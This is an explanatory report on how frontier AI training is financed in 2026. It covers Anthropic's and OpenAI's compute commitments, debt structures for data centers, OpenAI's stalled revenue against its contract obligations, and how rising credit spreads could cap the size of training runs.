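# How a Pullback in Investment Could Limit the Size of Frontier AI Training Runs

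## How frontier AI training is paid for

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications the chips perform. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Such a run occupies thousands of specialized chips for months. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, in a cluster that needed about 27 megawatts (MW) of electrical capacity. Companies now plan data center campuses of a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) or more. They usually describe a data center by its power capacity because the electricity supply limits how many chips it can run.

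Google and Meta can pay for data centers with earnings from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have no such earnings, and their money passes through several intermediaries before it pays for construction.

### From customers to building sites

The money for frontier AI training starts with customers, who pay for subscriptions and usage, and with shareholders, who buy new shares in the developer. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), a report on the prospectus for the company's share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the same prospectus that serving customers took $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion computing bill for the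 first half of the year, while about two-thirds went to training, research and internal use. Training therefore depends on what customers pay beyond the cost of serving them, and on investors for the rest.

The developer next signs compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years. These contracts are often "take-or-pay", meaning the developer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic, for example, owes Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 regardless of use. The provider is typically a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies with their own data centers, chiefly Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and by some counts Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out.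 Some hyperscalers also own shares in the developers that rent from them, an overlap known as circular financing.

Once it has a signed contract, the cloud company or builder can borrow. It needs the money early because chips and buildings are capital expenditure (capex), which the owner pays for up front and earns back over years. Lenders care a great deal about who has promised to pay. Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, and "investment grade" means the upper part of the scale. The hyperscalers have investment-grade ratings, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating when the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, described them as in effect renting the hyperscalers' creditworthiness along with their machines.

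The arrangement leaves very little on the developer's own books because other companies hold the assets and the debt. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, at the end of June, had about $321.4 billion in signed leases that had not yet begun.

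### One deal in detail

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion computing infrastructure program in the United States. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was then less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how outside lenders came to supply nearly all of the $50 billion, with one part for chips and the other for buildings.

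Anthropic agreed to lease more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's own AI processors, which Broadcom helps to make, for five years. A new company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments go to interest and repayment. AI XPV Platform is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for a single transaction. The racks are its collateral, the property that lenders can sell if the payments stop. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks, and together they committed $34.5 billion. They release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the SPV never borrows far in advance of receiving the equipment that secures the debt.

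The lenders do not all carry the same risk. They split the debt into three layers, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If the vehicle loses money, it repays the senior lenders before the junior ones. The senior lenders also have a backstop, which is one company's promise to cover another's payments. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then pays the senior lenders what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Broadcom lends no money itself, but its promise is valuable because it has a long record of steady income, which Anthropic lacks. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap between A2 and B as an upper bound on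 the value of the backstop, because the gap also reflects that A2 lenders are repaid first.

Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* observes that Broadcom's guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it, because Broadcom's own credit depends on selling AI chips. A slump that stopped Anthropic's payments would probably hurt Broadcom's sales too, and it would lower the price of used chips.

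The A1 rate is a spread, the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe benchmark. Lenders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so A1's spread is 100 basis points. Lenders can insure against default by buying a credit default swap (CDS), and its price shows how risky investors think the borrower is.

Separate loans pay for the buildings. Under this arrangement, called project finance, a single site's future rent supports the loans that build it. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity for Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic. At the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf contributes the land, the power connection and the construction work. Lenders provided $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest before the buildings were running. Fluidstack starts paying rent on a ten-year lease as TeraWulf hands over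 each building. If Fluidstack misses rent, Google can either pay the missed amount and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes toward the debt.

Much of this financing depends on Anthropic's ability to pay, because its payments support the chip loans directly and the construction loans through Fluidstack.

### What a gigawatt costs

The deal raised nearly $50 billion of debt for somewhat more than a gigawatt, which is in line with general estimates. In the September 2026 version of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion. Bank of America's analysts estimate an average of $49 billion per gigawatt, and $57 billion for the AI-specific sites of neoclouds, according to Infobae's *El gasto mundial en centros de datos se duplicará* (2026). A Bloomberg estimate for a site near Abilene, Texas, is much lower, at about $30 billion, according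 to Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026).

These figures differ less than they seem to, because part of the gap comes from which power each estimate counts. Van Nieuwerburgh divides by all the power the campus draws, including cooling; dividing by the power that reaches the computers gives about $49 billion per gigawatt. Most of the remaining gap comes from the price of the computers, which is $17 billion per gigawatt in the Bloomberg exercise, $28 billion in Van Nieuwerburgh's and $38 billion in the bank's average. The buildings, power equipment and cooling cost roughly $11 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt in all three calculations. So whoever finances a frontier campus is mainly financing chips, which lose value much faster than buildings do.

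Neoclouds that rent out chips and buildings together often earn $7 million to $13 million per megawatt a year, or $7 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, according to Creative Strategies' *Neoclouds*. Landlords who provide only a building with power earn $1.2 million to $2.3 million per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that owning a gigawatt costs a hyperscaler about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. That figure rises to $13 billion if the computers last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. This is almost exactly the range of the neoclouds' rents, so an owner's profit depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful.

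Some capacity available at short notice has cost far more in 2026. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis cited a price of $50 billion a year per gigawatt, using the example of SpaceX, which rents out data centers built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Clouded Judgement's *The Neocloud Boom* (2026) reports that SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is worth $15 billion a year and covers all of a site of about 300 MW, plus an unknown share of a second one. Dividing $15 billion by the first site's capacity gives $50 billion per gigawatt, but the contract's actual rate must be lower because the payment also covers part of the second site. Even so, the premium over long-term rents looks large.

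At long-term rents, a developer with $50 billion of yearly revenue that spent half of it on computing could rent roughly 2 to 3.5 GW for training and serving customers combined. To rent more, it would need faster growth or investors willing to cover the difference.

### The total, and how much of it is debt

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $413 billion in capital expenditures in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). They are on track to spend about $730 billion in 2026 and are expected to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time*. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that these four companies and Oracle will together spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate, for the first time.

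Through 2024, the largest technology companies covered most of their capex from that cash. They sold an average of about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, and about $120 billion in 2025, according to Chicago Booth. By November 4, 2026, the year's total had passed $370 billion, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. Bonds now pay for roughly a third of hyperscaler capex, and Goldman Sachs expects a similar share in 2027.

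Bonds are the most visible form of borrowing, but not the only one. Chicago Booth estimates that loans tied to particular data centers total about another $250 billion and private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) about $200 billion, though nobody can observe the private credit total directly. The hyperscalers have also signed about $675 billion of leases that have not yet begun. These arrangements put more debt on each building than the hyperscalers' own accounts suggest. Van Nieuwerburgh expects loans to cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the buildings and their power supply, and the hyperscalers' own money to go mainly into the computers.

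Shares in hyperscalers, chipmakers and AI cloud companies have fallen since October 2026, as The Straits Times reported late that month in *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. Lenders also now demand higher interest, as Mint described in November, so bonds that finance AI have lost value too.

### When money sets the limit

Several inputs limit the size of a training run, and the scarcest one decides. In the simplest form:

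largest run = min(what power allows, what chips allow, what money allows)

The size of a training run is limited by whichever input supports the smallest run, and more of any other input would not help. Capital is the limit when the available power and chips would allow a larger run but nobody will pay for it. Lenders may refuse, shareholders may object, or developers who could raise the money may doubt that a larger model would earn it back.

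A funding cap can slow the growth of training runs without stopping it. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the computation used in frontier runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If power and chips allowed that pace to continue but funding allowed only a doubling each year, the largest run would still set a record every year, but after two years it would be 4 times the starting size instead of 16. Slower growth is the mildest case. In more severe cases, the largest run would stay the same size from year to year, or new frontier runs would be smaller than earlier ones. A fall in size would take much more than a slowdown in spending, because chips already in place keep working. Developers would have to lose access to some of them or move them from training to serving customers, so evidence for slower growth is only weak evidence for a fall.

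For a long time researchers did not treat money as one of the limits to calculate. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 asked what was technically feasible. It examined power, chip manufacturing, training data and the delays inside very large computations. Its conclusion was that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. Epoch expected power to bind first and chip production second. It put the chips available for training at the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a wide margin of error. (Counting in "H100-equivalents" lets one add up different chips by their computing power.)

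The study briefly discussed whether anyone would pay for such a run, but left that question outside its scope. It estimated that the necessary cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch expected the run to draw about 6 GW. At 2026 prices of $41 billion to $57 billion per gigawatt, a cluster of that size would cost between $250 billion and $340 billion, which supports the study's estimate. The run would last less than a year, but somebody has to finance the cluster for its whole life.

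In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave data and energy as examples of bottlenecks that might slow progress before 2030. SemiAnalysis (2026) argued in July that data centers had been the main limit in 2025 and chips in early 2026, and that financing was now becoming one of the most significant obstacles. In August, however, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's deals that financing was unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. The two analyses, both written before the October sell-off, considered different borrowers. SemiAnalysis looked at computing capacity available to everyone, much of it from neoclouds that needed Nvidia to guarantee their revenue before they could borrow. Epoch looked at Anthropic, whose revenue had risen fivefold in five months and whose debts were backed by Google and Broadcom.

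## When AI revenue falls short of plan

Revenue growth matters because developers order computing capacity long before they know what customers will pay for it. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. If sales fall short of the forecast, the developer owes the same payments but has less money to make them.

### From missed sales to missed payments

A developer that misses its sales plan can cover the shortfall from cash for a while. A company with $100 billion in the bank and a $25 billion yearly shortfall could carry on unchanged for four years. The developer can also sell shares or borrow, though investors who have just seen a miss will probably want better terms.

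Some funding depends on the expansion going ahead. According to Mint's *Explained*, Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion, released in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity. If Anthropic slowed its expansion to save money, it could also delay some of this funding.

The developer can stop signing new contracts for computing capacity well before its cash runs out. Doing so breaks no existing contract and costs nothing up front, so it is probably the first way a revenue shortfall would reduce capacity. The reduction comes a year or more later, when the capacity it did not order would have arrived.

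If cash and new funding are not enough, the developer has to renegotiate the contracts it has signed. It can ask for a later start, a smaller volume or a lower price. The supplier may well agree, since suing a customer that cannot pay may recover little. But a supplier that has borrowed against the contract may need its lenders' consent. If the parties cannot agree, the developer defaults and eventually loses the machines.

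Until then, the developer keeps the computing capacity it pays for. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses one pool of capacity for training, research and customers. If customers used less of it than expected, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments and could use the idle chips for training. A moderate revenue shortfall could therefore leave more computing power for training in the short run but reduce how much the developer can order for later years.

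### Which contract terms matter

How much a developer can save by cutting back depends on its contracts. In a confidential prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. For example, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it used only $90 billion worth of computing, it would still owe Amazon the other $20 billion.

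Even "non-cancelable" contracts can be ended early in some circumstances. Anthropic can end its minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). It can also drop certain parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver them. Neither right lets Anthropic reduce its commitments because its own sales are weak.

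The SpaceX deal is much more flexible. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either company can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At the full rate, Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion at any one time, out of a headline value of nearly $45 billion. But SpaceX can leave too, and it has its own use for the machines. SpaceX said in the filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training its model Grok 5 at one of the sites involved.

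Much less is public about OpenAI's contracts. AIStockWire counted contracts worth $730.4 billion and found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of that total, so it is unclear whether OpenAI can cancel those contracts.

One exception is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, which OpenAI signed in May 2025. CoreWeave published it with some passages removed. In the published text, neither company has a general right to leave early, but either can end the agreement if the other commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, or enters bankruptcy proceedings. OpenAI must also warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay at any point in the next four months.

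If OpenAI stops paying and CoreWeave ends the agreement, CoreWeave must make its best efforts to sell the servers or set them up for another customer, and it subtracts the proceeds from what OpenAI owes. CoreWeave does not have to accept commercially unreasonable terms, and OpenAI remains liable for any servers left over.

So the cost of a default would depend heavily on the rental market. If OpenAI failed while its rivals were short of chips, CoreWeave could find new customers quickly and OpenAI would owe relatively little. In a general slump, OpenAI would owe the most. It also could not look for a replacement tenant by itself, because it may not rent out or resell the service unless CoreWeave agrees. (It can still use the servers to sell its own products.)

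Oracle is building data centers with up to 4.5 GW of capacity for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion, which runs for about five years from 2027, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). OpenAI probably has the most room to negotiate over sites where construction has barely begun, since Oracle has spent less on them. In November, after raising $20 billion, Oracle insisted that the contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That assurance appears to concern Oracle's ability to build the data centers, and OpenAI still has to pay for the capacity afterwards.

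AIStockWire reports that Anthropic had an estimated $451.2 billion of future payments on leases that had not started by September 30. Some of these leases depend on the landlord getting permits or financing. If lenders turned such a landlord down, Anthropic could be free of the payments but would also lose the capacity.

A take-or-pay clause cannot protect a supplier from a customer that cannot pay. CoreWeave warned its investors about this risk in a filing excerpted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, using OpenAI as an example.

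### OpenAI's missed target

OpenAI missed its goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, as well as its yearly revenue target for ChatGPT. It then missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026. By that time it had about $600 billion in future spending commitments.

In April, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told other company leaders she was worried that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Altman and Friar replied in a joint statement that any suggestion they were divided, or pulling back on new computing, was "ridiculous", according to Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*, which carried the Journal's article.

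By July, OpenAI had raised its projected computing spending through 2030 from roughly $600 billion to around $750 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*. It had a reasonable case for doing so, because several AI companies, including Anthropic, had run short of computing power in the spring, and their customers had suffered outages and rationing. OpenAI told its investors that more cautious companies had underestimated how fast demand would grow.

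*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that customers liked GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September, and that the company's revenue grew about 50% between the second and third quarters. Media reports put annualized revenue at about $70 billion, but in October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's own figure for the end of September was close to $50 billion.

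Most of that $20 billion difference seems to come from how people counted revenue. Investors got $68 billion by starting from $40 billion in August and adding the 70% growth that OpenAI later told them about, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who told CNBC that the $68 billion counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make comparison with Anthropic easier.

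Gross revenue is everything the customer pays, while net revenue leaves out the partner's share. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, the developer has $100 of gross revenue and $80 of net revenue. Net revenue is more useful here because OpenAI cannot pay for computing with money that its partners keep. The October correction was embarrassing but did not mean that customers had left.

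The December news was more serious because it compared OpenAI's revenue with the company's own earlier revenue and plan. On December 3, the Wall Street Journal reported that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the internal outlook for the quarter, according to the Journal's text in Hindustan Times (2026). The article compared this with around $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade.

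NDTV Profit calculates that the target must have been around $62 billion. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. The two numbers may describe the same plan, because steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would pass through about $63 billion at the end of November.

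The Journal's report of the miss relied on anonymous sources. OpenAI also calculates annualized revenue with its own formula, which adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product usage. Friar did confirm publicly that the third quarter had ended close to $50 billion.

OpenAI replied that it was still in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential. It pointed to cybersecurity products and to advertising, which had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, about 6% of the total. It also said its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

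The Journal's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. This can only be part of the explanation, because OpenAI released that model on November 17, when revenue had already been flat for more than six weeks. Before that release, OpenAI had dropped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's safety standards. Perhaps sales stalled because OpenAI had nothing new that customers wanted, but this is a guess based on the dates.

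So far OpenAI can cover the gap. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September and expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year. Huxiu puts that at 80% more than OpenAI planned in January. OpenAI is also trying to raise more from investors, though it has cut the size of the round.

### Commitments against revenue

OpenAI may owe much less than $750 billion by 2030. The Journal described that figure as projected spending in July and as commitments in December. OpenAI's signed contracts add up to a similar amount: about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon, $22 billion with CoreWeave and $20 billion with the chip company Cerebras. But some of these amounts are ceilings, and the contracts last five to eight years, so some payments would fall after 2030.

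For a rough calculation, suppose OpenAI pays $750 billion over the four years from 2027 to 2030, or about $188 billion a year. Its planned revenue was $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030, according to a July company presentation described by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. At a constant growth rate, revenue would rise by about 77% a year between those years.

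The table shows this in billions of dollars. The "rising payments" column spreads the same $750 billion in proportion to planned revenue.

| Year | Even payments | Rising payments | Revenue on plan | Revenue 20% below plan | Revenue flat at $50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 188 | 66 | 64 | 51 | 50 |
| 2028 | 188 | 116 | 112 | 90 | 50 |
| 2029 | 188 | 205 | 198 | 159 | 50 |
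| 2030 | 188 | 363 | 350 | 280 | 50 |
| Total | 750 | 750 | 724 | 579 | 200 |

If revenue met the plan, four years of it would almost cover the computing bill. If revenue were 20% below plan, the gap would be $171 billion, more than all the money on OpenAI's balance sheet. If revenue stayed flat, the gap would be $550 billion.

Assuming even payments makes 2027 look much worse than it probably will be. OpenAI's payments should grow as suppliers finish data centers, so the column with rising payments is more realistic. In that column, the 2027 gap is only about $15 billion whether revenue is 20% below plan or flat. By 2029, the yearly gap is $47 billion if revenue is 20% below plan and $155 billion if it is flat, so OpenAI could afford one bad year but not a second or third.

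The table leaves out staff, sales and all other costs, but the July presentation gives some idea of their size. It put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 and total cash burn at $278 billion. With revenue of about $760 billion over those five years, other costs would be at least $180 billion, or about $36 billion a year. If revenue stayed flat and payments followed the rising column, those costs and the computing bill would use up $130 billion during 2028, unless OpenAI raised more money or got its suppliers to accept less.

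### Lost customers or weak demand

OpenAI could be missing its plan because customers are moving to its rivals, or because customers overall are spending less on AI than developers expected. If the customers have gone to Anthropic, then Anthropic can use their money to rent the capacity that OpenAI gives up, and the largest training run may happen at a different company. If demand is weak everywhere, nobody takes over that capacity.

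There is good evidence that OpenAI has lost customers to rivals. The Journal's sources said in April that Google's Gemini had taken users from ChatGPT and that Anthropic had taken coding and business customers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model has more recently been gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models.

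Huxiu also reports that OpenAI's share of API spending, which is what customers pay to connect their own software to a model, fell from 23.9% around the release of GPT-6 to 5.9% for GPT-6.2. OpenAI's total revenue did not fall over that period, so this share probably reflects a small part of its business.

Anthropic's growth is harder to interpret. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. That is still very fast growth, but the increase was smaller in the third quarter than in the second. Demand may have weakened, but Anthropic's prospectus attributes the slowdown to a shortage of computing capacity. The company has an incentive to say this because it is selling shares, although the rationing in the spring makes the explanation believable.

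Anthropic's figures also end in September, before OpenAI's stall began in October, so they can't show whether Anthropic's growth slowed at the same time. Both companies were growing quickly in the third quarter, so industry revenue was almost certainly rising just before the stall. Fourth-quarter results from Anthropic and Google will be a much better test. If they show strong growth, the stall is mostly specific to OpenAI.

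Falling prices complicate the comparison further. Developers charge businesses by the token, a short piece of text, so revenue from usage is the number of tokens times the price. Tokens also get cheaper to produce, and newer models may need fewer of them for the same task. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. After a 40% cut, revenue stays the same only if customers run 67% more tasks. If OpenAI's customers have seen similar savings, their use could have grown a lot even though OpenAI's revenue was flat.

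That would be good news about demand, but OpenAI would still need enough revenue to pay its suppliers. Anthropic attributed its price cuts partly to greater efficiency and said it had preserved its margins. Greater efficiency lets the same chips handle more tasks, so a developer that has already committed to those chips needs more usage to occupy their full capacity.

Lost customers look like the better explanation for OpenAI's miss, but that doesn't mean Anthropic could take over OpenAI's contracts. Anthropic's own five largest computing deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Its third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by about half just to match that cost. Demand could keep rising quickly and the two companies could still earn too little to pay for everything they have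 ordered.

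## When lenders charge more or refuse

A developer can meet its sales plan and still lose capacity if the companies that build its data centers cannot borrow. Those companies depend on banks, insurers and bond funds, which became much more cautious in the autumn of 2026.

### How lenders size a loan

Lenders first look at how much rent a building earns. Suppose a data center building costs $1 billion and earns $120 million a year after running costs, or roughly $1.4 million per megawatt, which is toward the low end of what landlords earn. A lender wants some room for error, so it might require that income to be at least 1.25 times the yearly loan payments. The payments could then be at most $96 million a year.

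How large a loan $96 million can repay depends on the interest rate and the repayment period. If the borrower makes equal yearly payments, the annuity formula gives the size of each one:

payment = loan × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years. Setting the payment to $96 million and solving for the loan gives the largest loan the rent can support.

Lenders also limit the loan to a share of the cost, so that the builder loses its own money before they lose theirs. With a limit of 80%, they would lend at most $800 million against this building. The table shows the loan and the amount the builder has to add, in millions of dollars.

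| Interest rate | Loan over 15 years | Builder adds | Loan over 10 years | Builder adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 800 | 200 | 674 | 326 |
| 10% | 730 | 270 | 590 | 410 |
| 12% | 654 | 346 | 542 | 458 |

Over 15 years at 7%, the rent could support a loan of $874 million, so the 80% limit sets the loan size. In every other case, the rent sets it. The repayment period matters at least as much as the rate here. Shortening the 7% loan from 15 years to 10 reduces the amount the builder can borrow by $126 million, while raising the rate from 7% to 10% over 15 years reduces it by $70 million.

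The builder also earns a lower return on the larger sum it puts in. With the $800 million loan at 7%, it keeps about $32 million a year after payments, which is 16% of its own $200 million. At 10%, it keeps $24 million, or 9% of its own $270 million. The builder will own the building debt-free after the last payment, but that is a long wait when US Treasury bonds pay more than 5%. If rates rise far enough, the project isn't worth doing. 董 points out in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that if a project has to return 12% and loans cost nearly as much, almost no profit is left.

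The tenant's credit rating affects most of these numbers. A lender that trusts the tenant to pay will accept a lower rate, a thinner margin over the payments and a longer repayment period. If the tenant fails anyway, the lender has to rely on the collateral. A building with a power connection can be leased to another tenant, but chips lose value every year, so lenders want loans against them repaid sooner.

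Repaying a $1 billion loan for chips in equal yearly payments over five years costs about $246 million a year at 7.25% interest and about $316 million at 17.5%. The interest rate more than doubles, but the payment rises by only 29% because much of each payment goes to repaying the original billion. A developer that is short of chips might well agree to pay 29% more. If it can't, and the contract brings in only $246 million a year for repayment, a lender charging 17.5% would advance only $777 million, and the owner of the chips would have to find the other $223 million.

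### What changed in October 2026

Borrowing for AI was still cheap in June. Goldman Sachs' *Will AI-driven corporate debt strain credit markets?* described spreads at record lows despite heavy issuance, because bond buyers cared about total yield and little about the risk of default. That month the builder Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a North Dakota campus leased to CoreWeave. Borrowing for the same campus had required 10% six months earlier, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave’s borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%*.

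On October 13 and 14, investors sold CoreWeave's bonds so heavily that their yields rose above 15%. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) identifies no clear trigger, though a high inflation figure briefly lifted the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds above 5.30% on October 14. Higher Treasury yields make new loans more expensive. A Morgan Stanley strategist estimated that the best-rated data center bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and about 7% by November, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026).

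On December 2, Reuters published the most systematic evidence on how spreads had changed. It compared the spreads on 110 AI-related bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033 with those of three months earlier, using data from LSEG, a financial data company. The last column of the table shows each change as the extra interest on $1 billion of new debt.

| Bonds | Median rise in spread (basis points) | Extra interest per year |
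| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 | $1.5 million |
| Major cloud companies | 18 | $1.8 million |
| Chipmakers | 30 | $3.0 million |
| Data center projects | 118 | $11.8 million |
| Oracle | 178 | $17.8 million |
| CoreWeave (four unsecured bonds) | 557 | $55.7 million |

Companies do not pay this extra interest on most bonds they have already sold, because the rates are fixed. CoreWeave still pays 9.75% on the bonds it sold in April, even though someone buying them now would earn almost twice that. Higher spreads raise the interest on new loans, so they mostly hurt companies that still have a lot to build. Treasury yields also rose, which adds to the interest on new loans but is not included in the spreads.

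Oracle's spread rose far more than those of the other large cloud companies because its debt is much larger than the cash it generates and it is counting on payments from OpenAI.

Within the project group, the tenant seems to make a large difference. Spreads rose by 61 basis points for Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data center to Amazon, and by 290 for Galaxy's Helios campus, which CoreWeave rents. These are only two projects, and they may differ in other ways, such as how close they are to completion, but the gap is consistent with bondholders worrying about who will pay the rent.

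A strong tenant doesn't fully protect the builder, though. According to Xataka's *El nuevo cuello de botella de la IA no son los chips*, the debt on a site that data center operator QTS built for Microsoft has become more expensive since April, while the cost of Microsoft's own debt has barely changed. CleanSpark, a Bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, had to offer 7.875% interest in early autumn and sell its $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, so it received about $35 million less than it must repay. It also promised to repay the debt in installments.

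Meta's rating cannot remove the risk of delay, since rent normally starts only when the building is ready. Reuters reports that S&P downgraded Edged Compute's bonds in November after late power lines pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028. Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, writes that lenders increasingly want finished projects, faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral (Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*). Invesco would benefit from such terms, but CleanSpark's concessions show that borrowers are granting some of them. Faster repayment shrinks the loan even if the rate stays the same, so spreads alone understate how much harder borrowing has become.

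### Why CoreWeave has two interest rates

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5% in early December. In November, however, the company said it expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan secured by chips, and that the loan would cover more than 90% of the related spending.

If CoreWeave fails, its unsecured bondholders share what remains after secured lenders have taken their collateral. The secured loans are delayed-draw term loans, which CoreWeave borrows in stages. Each is tied to a particular customer's contract, so the lender can rely on both the chips and the customer's payments.

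The price of CoreWeave's credit default swaps helps to check whether collateral can explain a gap of ten percentage points. On November 25, insuring its debt for five years cost 1,314 basis points, or $131,400 a year for every $1 million, according to *KI-Schulden* (2026). Roughly speaking,

spread = yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost

Traders usually assume that unsecured lenders lose 60% in a default. On that assumption, the price implies about a 22% chance of default each year, or roughly two-thirds over five years. If a secured lender to the same company would lose only 10%, it would need 2.2 percentage points (22% × 10%) to cover its expected losses, compared with about 13 points for an unsecured lender. So collateral could explain the whole gap, even if both lenders agreed about how likely CoreWeave was to fail.

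The two-thirds figure is probably too high as a forecast. Sellers of insurance charge for taking a risk as well as for expected losses. A small transaction can also move the price, because even large companies' swaps can trade fewer than ten times a day, according to KSL's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?*. In late November, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28% (Protos, 2026). The same type of swap cost 501 basis points for SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, 356 for Oracle and 94 for Alphabet, so investors clearly see CoreWeave as a special case.

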